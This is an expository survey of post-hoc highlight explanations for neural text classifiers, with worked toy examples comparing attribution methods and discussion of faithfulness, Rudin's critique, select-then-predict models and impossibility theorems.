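# Post-hoc highlight explanations of neural models: criticisms and defences

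## What highlight explanations are and what they claim

A highlight explanation is a part of a model's input, such as a few words of a review or a region of a photograph, that people present as the reason for the model's output. Most of these models are neural networks, which compute their outputs from very large sets of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. Highlights are short and easy to read, but researchers have argued since the late 2010s over whether they describe the model accurately.

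The usual test case is a text classifier, which takes a passage and scores each label on a fixed list. A sentiment classifier, for instance, scores a film review as positive or negative. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, give the example of a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous". The label is negative, and the two quoted words are an obvious highlight. They define highlights as subsets of the input (words, phrases or sentences) that explain a prediction. They distinguish highlights from free-text explanations, which can include facts that the input never mentions.

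Many authors call a highlight an "extractive rationale", and in work on fact-checking the term is "evidence". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, prefer "highlight" because "rationale" suggests that the model had human-like intentions. In their notation, a highlight of an n-word text is a string of n zeros and ones, with a 1 for each marked word. The string comes with the claim that the marked words were important to the decision.

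People have practical reasons for wanting to know which words influenced a model's output. Someone disputing a decision can point to an unmarked word and argue that the model wrongly ignored it. A developer can separate errors where the model used the wrong part of the text from those where it used the right part but still reached the wrong label. A user with no view of their own may trust the model less if the marks fall on commas. These examples come from Jacovi and Goldberg, and all of these uses fail if the marked words had little to do with the output.

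### Post-hoc highlights and select-then-predict models

Post-hoc highlights come from a calculation run on an already trained model that was not designed to provide them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of such methods for text, explains their appeal. The calculation does not affect the model's performance, and it suits legal proceedings, where a company may have to account for a decision long after making it. Models designed to explain themselves usually need separate work for each task, and industry rarely builds them. The survey also notes the standing objection that it may be unreasonable to expect explanations from a model not built to give them.

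The main alternative for highlights is the select-then-predict model. One part, the selector $m_s$, picks the highlight, and another part, the predictor $m_p$, sees only the highlighted words:

$$m(x) = m_p\bigl(m_s(x)\odot x\bigr)$$

The symbol ⊙ means that every word marked 0 is removed. Training the two parts together is difficult because selecting a word is an all-or-nothing step. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) avoid this difficulty by training in stages. They train an ordinary classifier, score its input words with a post-hoc method, extract the highest-scoring snippets, and train a new classifier on those snippets alone. The scores need not describe the original classifier correctly, because the final classifier sees only the snippets.

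That guarantee covers only the predictor and does not explain why the selector chose those words. Post-hoc highlights cannot offer even this much, because an ordinary classifier processes the whole text, and marking three words afterwards does not remove the others from the computation.

### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg separate two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Suppose a sentiment classifier had learned that short reviews tend to be negative, and ignored vocabulary. A highlight on "extraordinarily horrendous" would then be plausible but unfaithful, while a highlight on a full stop might be faithful but implausible.

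A judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it.

### Scoring the words

Nearly every post-hoc highlight starts from attribution scores, numbers that state how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The methods for computing them differ, and a toy model small enough to know completely makes the differences visible. It accepts four inputs and returns a score for positive sentiment:

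| Input | Positive-sentiment score |
|---|---|
| no words | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "bad" | −1 |
| "not bad" | +0.5 |

On its own, "bad" scores −1 and "not" scores 0. Together they score 0.5, which is 1.5 more than the sum of their separate scores. Most of what follows is about how to divide that 1.5 between the two words.

**Occlusion.** The most direct method removes one part of the input and records the change. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

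$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i=0]})$$

where the second term is the score once a zero has taken the place of part i. The zero is a baseline, the reference input against which a method measures contributions. For text the baseline may also consist of padding tokens, the filler symbols that bring passages to equal length. The technique began with images, where researchers slid a grey patch across a picture and watched the score. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies the idea to language, erasing words and phrases as well as units inside the network. It also looks for erasures that improve a decision, as a way of finding words that the model should not have relied on.

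In the toy model, deleting "not" takes the score from 0.5 to −1, so "not" gets 1.5. Deleting "bad" takes it from 0.5 to 0, so "bad" gets 0.5. These add up to 2, four times the score they are meant to explain. The total is too high because deleting either word removes the combination, so occlusion credits the combination's full contribution of 1.5 to both words. For "bad", that 1.5 is added to the word's own score of −1, which gives 0.5.

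**Gradient times input.** Occlusion needs a separate run of the model for every word. A gradient takes a single backward pass through the network. It measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes, and the method multiplies that rate by the number itself:

$$\phi_i = x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Words enter a neural network as lists of numbers called embeddings, so a word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its list. Some implementations use the length of the gradient vector instead. Madsen and colleagues point out that this length doesn't show whether a word counted for or against the label.

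A gradient needs values between "word absent" and "word present", which the toy model lacks. The simplest formula that fits all four scores is $f(n,b) = 1.5nb - b$, where n and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). At "not bad", the gradient is 1.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad", the same as the occlusion scores. The two methods agree here because the formula is so simple. A gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and in a real network that response can be zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only variable gets no credit for the output.

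**Integrated Gradients.** Their remedy is to add up gradients along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A program replaces the integral with a sum over small steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which provides a simple check on the arithmetic. For text, they recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline, although it matches no actual word. They tried the method on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer sought. The words "how many" scored high for numerical questions, as one would hope, but so did the name "charles" for yes/no questions, because the network had learned a coincidence in the training data.

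With no words as the baseline, "not" gets 0.75 and "bad" gets −0.25 in the toy model. These scores sum to 0.5, as they must, and "bad" has changed sign. If the baseline is "bad" alone, "not" gets 1.5 and "bad" gets 0, because only "not" differs between the baseline and the input.

Integrated Gradients also depends on how the model behaves between the baseline and the input. The formula $1.5n^2b - b$ gives each of the four phrases the same score as before, but with the no-words baseline, Integrated Gradients now gives 1 and −0.5. Two models that score every text identically can therefore receive different attributions, because the path runs through inputs that no one can type.

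**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, do without gradients. Their method, LIME, makes many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model g to the results. In the fit, copies close to the original count for more:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad g(z)=w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word i is kept in the copy, π(z) is the closeness weight, and $w_i$ is the score of word i. Capping the explanation at K words keeps it readable. The aim is local faithfulness, which means g should match the model near this one text, regardless of what the model does elsewhere.

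The paper's best-known example shows why people adopted such tools. A non-neural classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers, and so exposed a problem that was not visible from the accuracy figure. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

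The user chooses how strongly the fit favours copies close to the input, a setting that most readers of a highlight will never see. In the toy model, this choice determines whether the score for "bad" is positive or negative. Suppose the fit uses all four inputs and each deleted word multiplies a copy's weight by q. The fitted scores are then $1.5/(1+q)$ for "not" and $0.5 - 1.5q/(1+q)$ for "bad". With equal weights (q = 1), the scores are 0.75 and −0.25. At q = ½, "bad" gets 0. As q shrinks towards 0, the scores approach the occlusion values, 1.5 and 0.5.

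**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remove that freedom by borrowing from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team, treats the n words as a set N of players and averages what word i adds to every possible subset S of the others:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

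The fraction comes from adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change each word makes. If "not" comes first, it adds 0, and "bad" then adds 0.5. If "bad" comes first, it adds −1, and "not" then adds 1.5. The averages are 0.75 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad", which is each word's effect on its own plus half of the shared 1.5.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of word scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing word must score zero, and a word's score must not fall when the model changes so that the word contributes more. They also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values exactly. The theorem assumes an agreed value for the model's output when a word is absent. For real text, someone has to choose how to define that value, by deleting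 the word, masking it, or averaging over possible replacements. Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A 30-word review has more than a billion subsets of words, so programs sample them.

In the toy model, Shapley values match Integrated Gradients from the empty baseline, but the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. They report that for inputs of 1 and 3 and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, while the Shapley method splits it evenly. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

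**Attention weights.** Many language models contain attention layers, which combine information from different words by weighted averaging. The weights come from learned match scores $s_i$:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, and the model has already computed them, so reading them as importance scores takes almost no extra work. Jain and colleagues, for example, take the weights from a special summary token to each word in the next-to-last layer and average them over that layer's attention heads.

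The toy model has no attention layer, so it has no attention weights. If it had one, both weights would be positive, and neither could show that "bad" pulled the score down. In the later layers of larger models, the vector at a word's position may also contain information from every other word, so a large weight at "bad" need not mean that the word "bad" mattered. Researchers have argued for years over whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) is a prominent reply to the sceptics.

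The toy scores, side by side:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline no words | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline "bad" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| LIME, q = ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Under occlusion, "bad" counts as helping the phrase to a positive score, because adding it raises the score when "not" is already present. Shapley values give the opposite answer because adding "bad" lowers the score on average across the two orders in which the words can be added. Both statements about the score are true, and no further fact about the model could settle the question, since the four numbers describe it completely. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a similar two-variable example that an attribution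 has meaning only relative to choices such as the baseline, and that authors should report those choices.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Disagreement alone does not prove any method wrong, but a reader who sees a highlight without knowing the choices behind it cannot tell which question it answers.

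### From scores to a highlight

A further rule turns the scores into a highlight. The most common is the top-k rule, which marks the k highest-scoring words wherever they appear in the text. Jain and colleagues compare it with a contiguous rule, which marks the unbroken span of k words with the highest total score. They set k to between 10% and 30% of the text, depending on the dataset. A longer highlight gives their final classifier more words to use but is harder to read.

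The rule discards information. With k = 1, every row of the table above yields the same highlight, "not". With k = 2, every row marks both words. Either way, the highlights hide the methods' disagreement over "bad", and a reader who sees that word marked beside a positive verdict cannot tell whether it counted for or against the verdict. Some implementations rank by absolute score, which mixes words that opposed the decision with those that supported it. Ranking by signed score tends to leave the opposing words out. If the words ranked k and k + 1 have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in either score can also change which word is marked.

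### Complaints and present uses

Critics make three complaints about post-hoc highlights. The first is that they are unstable, since many change a great deal when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The second is that they are manipulable, since whoever controls the model can shape what the highlight shows. The third and most serious is that they are misleading, because the marked words are often not what the model relied on.

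Evidence for the last complaint is hard to gather without assuming the answer. One standard test, comprehensiveness, measures how far the model's score drops when the highlighted words are removed, and a larger drop counts as more faithful. Another, sufficiency, measures the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, and a smaller drop counts as more faithful. Both tests produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on, such as a sentence with most of its words missing. The model's behaviour on these fragments may be a poor guide to its behaviour on whole sentences. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP have the same problem because they also compute their scores from fragments.

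Highlights are still used despite all this. Madsen and colleagues describe Shapley values as heavily used in industry. In law, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which statutes apply to a case and uses its attention weights over sentences as the explanation. The paper cites the dispute over attention, supports the defenders' position, and checks the weights by removing the top-scoring sentences to see whether the prediction changes. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) addresses fact-checking, where a highlight may link a phrase in a claim to the matching phrase in the evidence instead of marking single words.

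Highlights have a newer use with language models that answer questions from documents supplied with the question. Such a model can draw on the documents or on its training, and the answer alone does not show which. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) built cases where the source is known. One passage falsely places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. If a model that would otherwise answer "Newport" now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and an accurate highlight should fall there. Across five language models, all four scoring methods they tried became less accurate as the passages grew longer.

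## Arguments about what a faithful highlight must do

Researchers test whether a highlight has the properties they expect of a faithful explanation, because there is no record of the model's reasons to compare it with. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* sorts these tests by the three assumptions it identifies behind them.

### Three assumptions and a counterexample

The **model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method that gives different highlights for two models with identical predictions is unfaithful. The **prediction assumption** is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a highlight would be unfaithful if a harmless edit changed it but not the output. The **linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input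 matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. The paper lists this last assumption without endorsing it.

| Assumption | Tests that lean on it |
|---|---|
| Model | Retraining a model so that its predictions stay the same but its highlights change; checking whether a simple stand-in, such as LIME's linear model, reproduces the original predictions; asking people to guess the model's output from the explanation |
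| Prediction | Replacing words with synonyms, or adding a constant to every input number, and seeing whether the highlight changes |
| Linearity | Deleting the highlighted words, or keeping only those (comprehensiveness and sufficiency) |

Experiments on attention weights fall under two of these headings. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes two such experiments. One team looked for alternative weights separately for each text. A second team objected that this did not produce a working model, and trained a whole substitute model instead. The first design relies mainly on the prediction assumption and the second on the model assumption. Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data so that they know what the model should rely on, but they still have to infer from its predictions that it learned the cue, which is a modest use of the model assumption.

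All three assumptions fail for a simple classifier. Suppose two programs each label a review positive if it contains "superb" or "delightful". Program A checks for "superb" first and stops if it finds it, while Program B checks for "delightful" first. Both programs process a review that calls a film "superb and delightful".

Programs A and B give the same answer for every possible review, but on this one A got its answer from "superb" and B from "delightful". A faithful method should therefore give them different highlights, which is inconsistent with the model assumption. Occlusion and SHAP cannot distinguish the two programs because they use only inputs and outputs. Shapley values give each word half the credit for both programs.

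If we replace "superb" with "splendid", a word that neither program looks for, Program A goes on to "delightful" and returns the same verdict. The correct highlight moves from "superb" to "delightful", which a stability test would penalize. If we instead delete "superb" from the original review, the verdict is still positive, so the correct highlight for A gets a comprehensiveness of zero.

It is fair to say that both programs follow the rule "either word will do" and that the order of the search is a detail, but a highlight cannot express "either". Treating the order as a detail also requires deciding which steps of a computation count as reasoning, and researchers have not agreed on this for neural networks. The assumptions are better treated as rules of thumb. A failed test is evidence against a highlight, but weaker evidence when the text contains several words that would each have been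 enough.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Most researchers have used these tests to show that a method is *not* faithful. A single counterexample can show this, whereas proving that a method is faithful might require checking every possible input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* calls this trend unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that loses information, so anyone who looks for an input where it departs from what the model did will find one. The paper describes strictly faithful explanation as a "unicorn" and proposes studying when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

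The paper proposes two kinds of grade. One applies to a model and task, so that a method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering. The other applies to a region of the input space, or even a single input, so that a user could rely on some highlights from a method that fails elsewhere. The paper leaves the measures to later work. However, any grade has to come from a test, and so depends on the assumption behind that test. A low average comprehensiveness could mean that the highlights are poor, or that the reviews are full of redundant praise.

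### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) also starts from the fact that explanations are approximations, but concludes that people should stop relying on them for serious decisions. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the behaviour of a model too complex to follow. If the simple model matched the complex one on every input, people could use the simple one instead. So if the complex model is needed, its explanation must be wrong on some inputs.

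The argument is strongest when it considers what the user knows. An explanation method that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person reading one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. A high average rate of agreement is therefore little help to a judge deciding a single defendant's case.

Matching a model's predictions does not make an explanation faithful either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two can look much like one that uses race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on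 race beyond those correlations. The case is also a practical counterexample to the model assumption, at least when "the same predictions" means the same predictions on the people in a dataset.

Rudin's argument applies quite directly to LIME, whose linear fit is a second model of this kind, although only a local one. A highlight by itself predicts nothing, and it can be incomplete without being false. "Program A stopped at 'superb'" is exactly true of the review above, even though it doesn't describe what A would do with any other review. Rudin's argument shows that an incomplete highlight is wrong only if readers assume that the unmarked words had no influence, as many probably do.

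Rudin also objects that explanations can be incomplete. A photograph of a husky can produce nearly the same map of important pixels for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Researchers who print only the map for the correct label hide this problem. Rudin prefers to call such outputs "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

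Rudin proposes using models that people can follow in the first place. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. This evidence is less helpful for text, because Rudin's claim that simple models usually match complex ones is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age, and a review is a string of words. *No silver bullet* adds that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and argues that even standard examples, such as decision trees, need explaining.

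### The defence from idealisation

Several philosophers argue that the falsehoods in explanations do not disqualify them. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares two false scientific models. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles never interact. Their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature when pressure is low and temperature is high, so the false assumption helps people see what does matter. In 2021 a Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution with deposits from roads spreading only 5 km and deposits from farms spreading much further. This simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed it. Sullivan adopts an account of idealisation on which a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the result.

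Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, applies this line of thought to scientific uses of machine learning, using the term "bounded factivity" for truth within limits that the explainer states openly. Oh also argues, against Rudin, that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model, so anyone who accepts the first kind of imperfection should accept the second. This parity holds if the aim is to learn about the world, but not if the aim is to learn why a particular decision was made. The interpretable model produced that decision, so its rules describe it exactly.

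The defence works well in Oh's main case. A team trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes from images of pancreatic tissue, and used attention and attribution scores to see which structures the networks relied on. The maps suggested, among other things, that fat cells lay closer to the hormone-producing islets in patients with diabetes. The researchers then measured those distances in the tissue and tested the association statistically, controlling for age, sex and body mass. An inaccurate map could have wasted their time, but it could not have affected the measurements.

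A defendant or a loan applicant has nothing comparable to measure. They want to know about the model, and the highlight is their only evidence. Even in science, the defence has narrowed. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not together justify a claim about how the phenomenon is structured, but can support a candidate hypothesis if there is outside corroboration.

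### What bounds would a highlight need?

Oh concedes that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet, and cites proofs that SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how some networks behave. Sullivan gets closer to a usable rule. The one that suits highlights best is "elimination". Let X be the full set of input features, I the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and b the original model. Then

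$$b(X - Y) = b(X)\quad\text{for every } Y\subseteq I$$

Under one definition, a highlight is faithful only if removing any combination of unmarked words leaves the decision unchanged. This is much stricter than sufficiency, which removes all the unmarked words at once. If a 30-word review has 5 marked words, the other 25 can be removed in about 34 million combinations. Most of those leave broken sentences, so the problem of out-of-distribution inputs returns. A highlight that covers the whole review passes automatically, so the definition must also require the smallest set of words that works.

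Even then, elimination cannot identify which word the model used. For program A, "superb" and "delightful" each pass on their own. The rule can show that the marked words are enough for the verdict. That is useful to know, but it is a weaker claim than most readers will take from a highlight.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly, but doubted that LIME and SHAP would satisfy it reliably, because researchers have built models for which both methods hide the most important feature. The methods also fail to meet a simpler requirement, that the explanation reproduce every prediction of the original model. In tests that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement.

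A looser rule, requiring success only with some minimum probability, may be good enough for a developer looking for bugs across thousands of predictions. It is less useful to someone disputing a single decision, who wants the actual reason rather than the most probable one. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) argues more generally that nobody can evaluate an explanation method objectively without first specifying its purpose.

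Physicists also know roughly where the gas law stops working, and use a different equation at high pressure. They know what the law leaves out, too. Highlights come without this information. A reader can't tell from a particular review that its scores are unreliable, and may never have heard of a baseline.

### Do select-then-predict models escape?

Applied to highlights, Rudin's advice points to the select-then-predict model, whose predictor receives only the marked words. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) introduced this design for text. It requires a highlight to be short and to give nearly the same prediction as the full text, and it explicitly assumes that a short selection is interpretable. The selector learns from whether the final prediction is right, with a penalty that keeps the selection short, and is given no labels showing which words to mark.

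This training does not prevent the selector from working out the answer itself and encoding it in the choice of words. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a model that does this. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text, and the selector marks the first word if the classifier's answer is positive or the first two if it is negative. A predictor is then trained to recover the answer from the marked words. The predictor sees only the highlight, as the design requires, but the highlight does not explain how the classifier reached its answer. A less obvious version marks the three most positive words when the answer is positive and the three most negative when it is negative. Its highlights would look reasonable, and a single neural network could learn to imitate the whole selection procedure.

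Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "Trojan explanations" for highlights that carry information in a form readers would not expect. They looked for signs of these in trained models by giving a new classifier only the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, with no words. For the 2016 design, the classifier reached 69% accuracy on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41% on news articles with four possible topics, where chance is 25%. For the staged method of Jain and colleagues, it reached 54% and 35%. In a second test, the classifier got only the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On the news articles, it reached 47% for the 2016 design, compared with 41% when the same counts came from the full text.

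These results show that the information is available but, as the paper acknowledges, not that the predictor uses it. Some of the information could also have an innocent explanation. If reviewers tend to leave their complaints until the end, a highlight that marks the complaints in a negative review will tend to fall near the end, and its position will help to predict the label.

A selector can also mislead without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who was "only disappointed" that a film about the history of Iran was so short. The selector has learned to mark words that people would mark, and also that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews. It reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but passes the predictor the word "disappointed", which people would find a more acceptable reason. The predictor then answers "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the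 verdict, but readers would have no reason to try that from seeing the highlight.

They trace these failures to a difference between two kinds of attribution. Causal attribution describes the steps that led to an output, and the highlight correctly shows one of them, that the predictor saw only the highlighted words. Social attribution is the intention people read into those steps. A reader may take a highlight for a summary made before any decision, or for evidence chosen to support a decision already made. A jointly trained select-then-predict model guarantees neither, because its selector may or may not have settled the answer first. Such models are also usually less accurate than similar models that read the full text, with error increases ranging from 0% to 199% depending on the method and dataset.

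Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable the selector is. They trained two select-then-predict models on film-review sentences and replaced single nouns, verbs or adjectives with words of similar meaning. Human raters judged that 91 of 100 sampled replacements preserved the sentiment. When a replacement left the prediction unchanged, the highlight still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for the other. In the less stable model, which was also the more accurate one, over 70% of the highlight changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students with machine-learning knowledge saw ten of a model's decisions and were then asked to match highlights to original and edited sentences. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, close to chance.

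Under the prediction assumption, this instability would make the highlights unfaithful. But here the highlight is exactly what the predictor received, so when the highlight changed, the predictor's input changed too. The experiment showed that people cannot anticipate what the selector will choose. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a highlight without knowing why the selector chose it is no better than accepting an unexplained prediction.

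The two teams disagree about the remedy. Jacovi and Goldberg would reverse the order, so that the model predicts from the full text, then selects words, then checks that those words alone produce the same prediction. The selector cannot influence a prediction already made, and accuracy does not suffer. The highlight is only supporting evidence and may leave out some of what the model used, so "delightful" would be an acceptable highlight for program A. Zheng and colleagues want selection to come first, with a selector that people can understand. They object that the checking step runs the model on sentences with masked words, where its answers may be arbitrary.

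It is hard to ensure that a model selects its highlight before making any decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the selector would have to summarise the text without any access to the task, and they knew of no model that worked this way. The staged method of Jain and colleagues does not meet this requirement, because its highlights come from a classifier that has already learned the task. The selection may therefore still depend on a hidden decision. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) still describes joint training, in which the selector and predictor learn together from the accuracy of the final answer, with added terms to keep the highlight short and coherent.

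## Mathematical limits on what a highlight can reveal

Some theorems limit what a person can learn about a model from attribution scores, even when the scores are computed without error. The best known are in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, where Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing for inferring how a model behaves near a given input.

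Many users want this kind of local knowledge. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

### Equal scores, opposite slopes

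A model with a single input number t is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare three functions made of straight lines, each continuing in the same direction just past t = 1:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at t = 0.5, then falls to 1 at t = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
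| The larger of t and 1 − t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients adds up the slope along the path from baseline to input. For the function with the peak, that is 4 × ½ − 2 × ½ = 1, the same as for f(t) = t. SHAP gives the same numbers, because with only one feature it subtracts the output at the baseline from the output at the input. But to increase the output, one would raise t in the first row and lower it in the second. In the third row the attribution is zero even though the output changes with t, so the reading in the cancer study is unsafe.

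An attribution of 1 correctly measures how far the output at the input exceeds the output at the baseline, but it doesn't determine how the output responds to a small change in t.

### How the proof works

Bilodeau and colleagues consider every method with two properties. **Completeness** is the sum rule familiar from Integrated Gradients, except that the baseline may now be a distribution μ of inputs, such as the training data:

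$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

**Linearity** requires that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

Together, the properties extend the one-dimensional example to models with any number of features. Suppose a model accepts hundreds of inputs but uses only one, t. By linearity, t gets the same score as if it were the only input, and completeness fixes that score, so the method cannot distinguish between the functions in the example.

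The theorem models the user as running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with feature j near the input, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores φ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability h(φ), where h can be any rule. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Each is measured on whichever model in the class makes it lowest.

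A user who ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on complete and linear scores can beat this:

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

The proof uses two models with identical scores, one satisfying each hypothesis. Any rule based on these scores must reject with the same probability τ for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − τ and its sensitivity is at most τ.

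Such a pair exists only if the class of possible models includes ones that follow whatever behaviour the user is asking about within a small interval around the input, and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Some of the baseline must also lie outside the interval. Adjusting the outer pieces can then give the score any desired value without changing the behaviour near the input. Neural networks of modest size can form these shapes if they are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Linear models cannot, and the common methods describe them correctly.

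The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete and ignore the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, a gradient identifies perfectly whether the output responds to a feature. The original argument for Integrated Gradients was that the gradient is zero at a point where the output has levelled off. Both methods are correct there, because the gradient measures the effect of small changes around that point and Integrated Gradients measures the total change from the baseline. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods, including LIME and occlusion, all approximate the model over some neighbourhood. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the approximation error.

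### When an explanation rules nothing out

Perhaps a user has no interest in slopes and would be glad to learn anything about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, allow for this by leaving the user's question open. They start with a class of functions that the model might be. Seeing the prediction for an input $x_0$ narrows the class to the functions that agree with it, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. Seeing the explanation as well narrows it to those that also have the same explanation, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if the second class is strictly less complex:

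$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

The measure $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which describes how well a class can fit noise. Draw n random inputs $x_i$, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the class that matches the labels best:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\bigl(\sigma_1 g(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n g(x_n)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

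If the models consistent with an explanation can fit random labels as well as the full class of models can, the explanation has not usefully constrained what the model does on other inputs. By this standard, an explanation that merely repeats the prediction is worthless, even though it is perfectly faithful.

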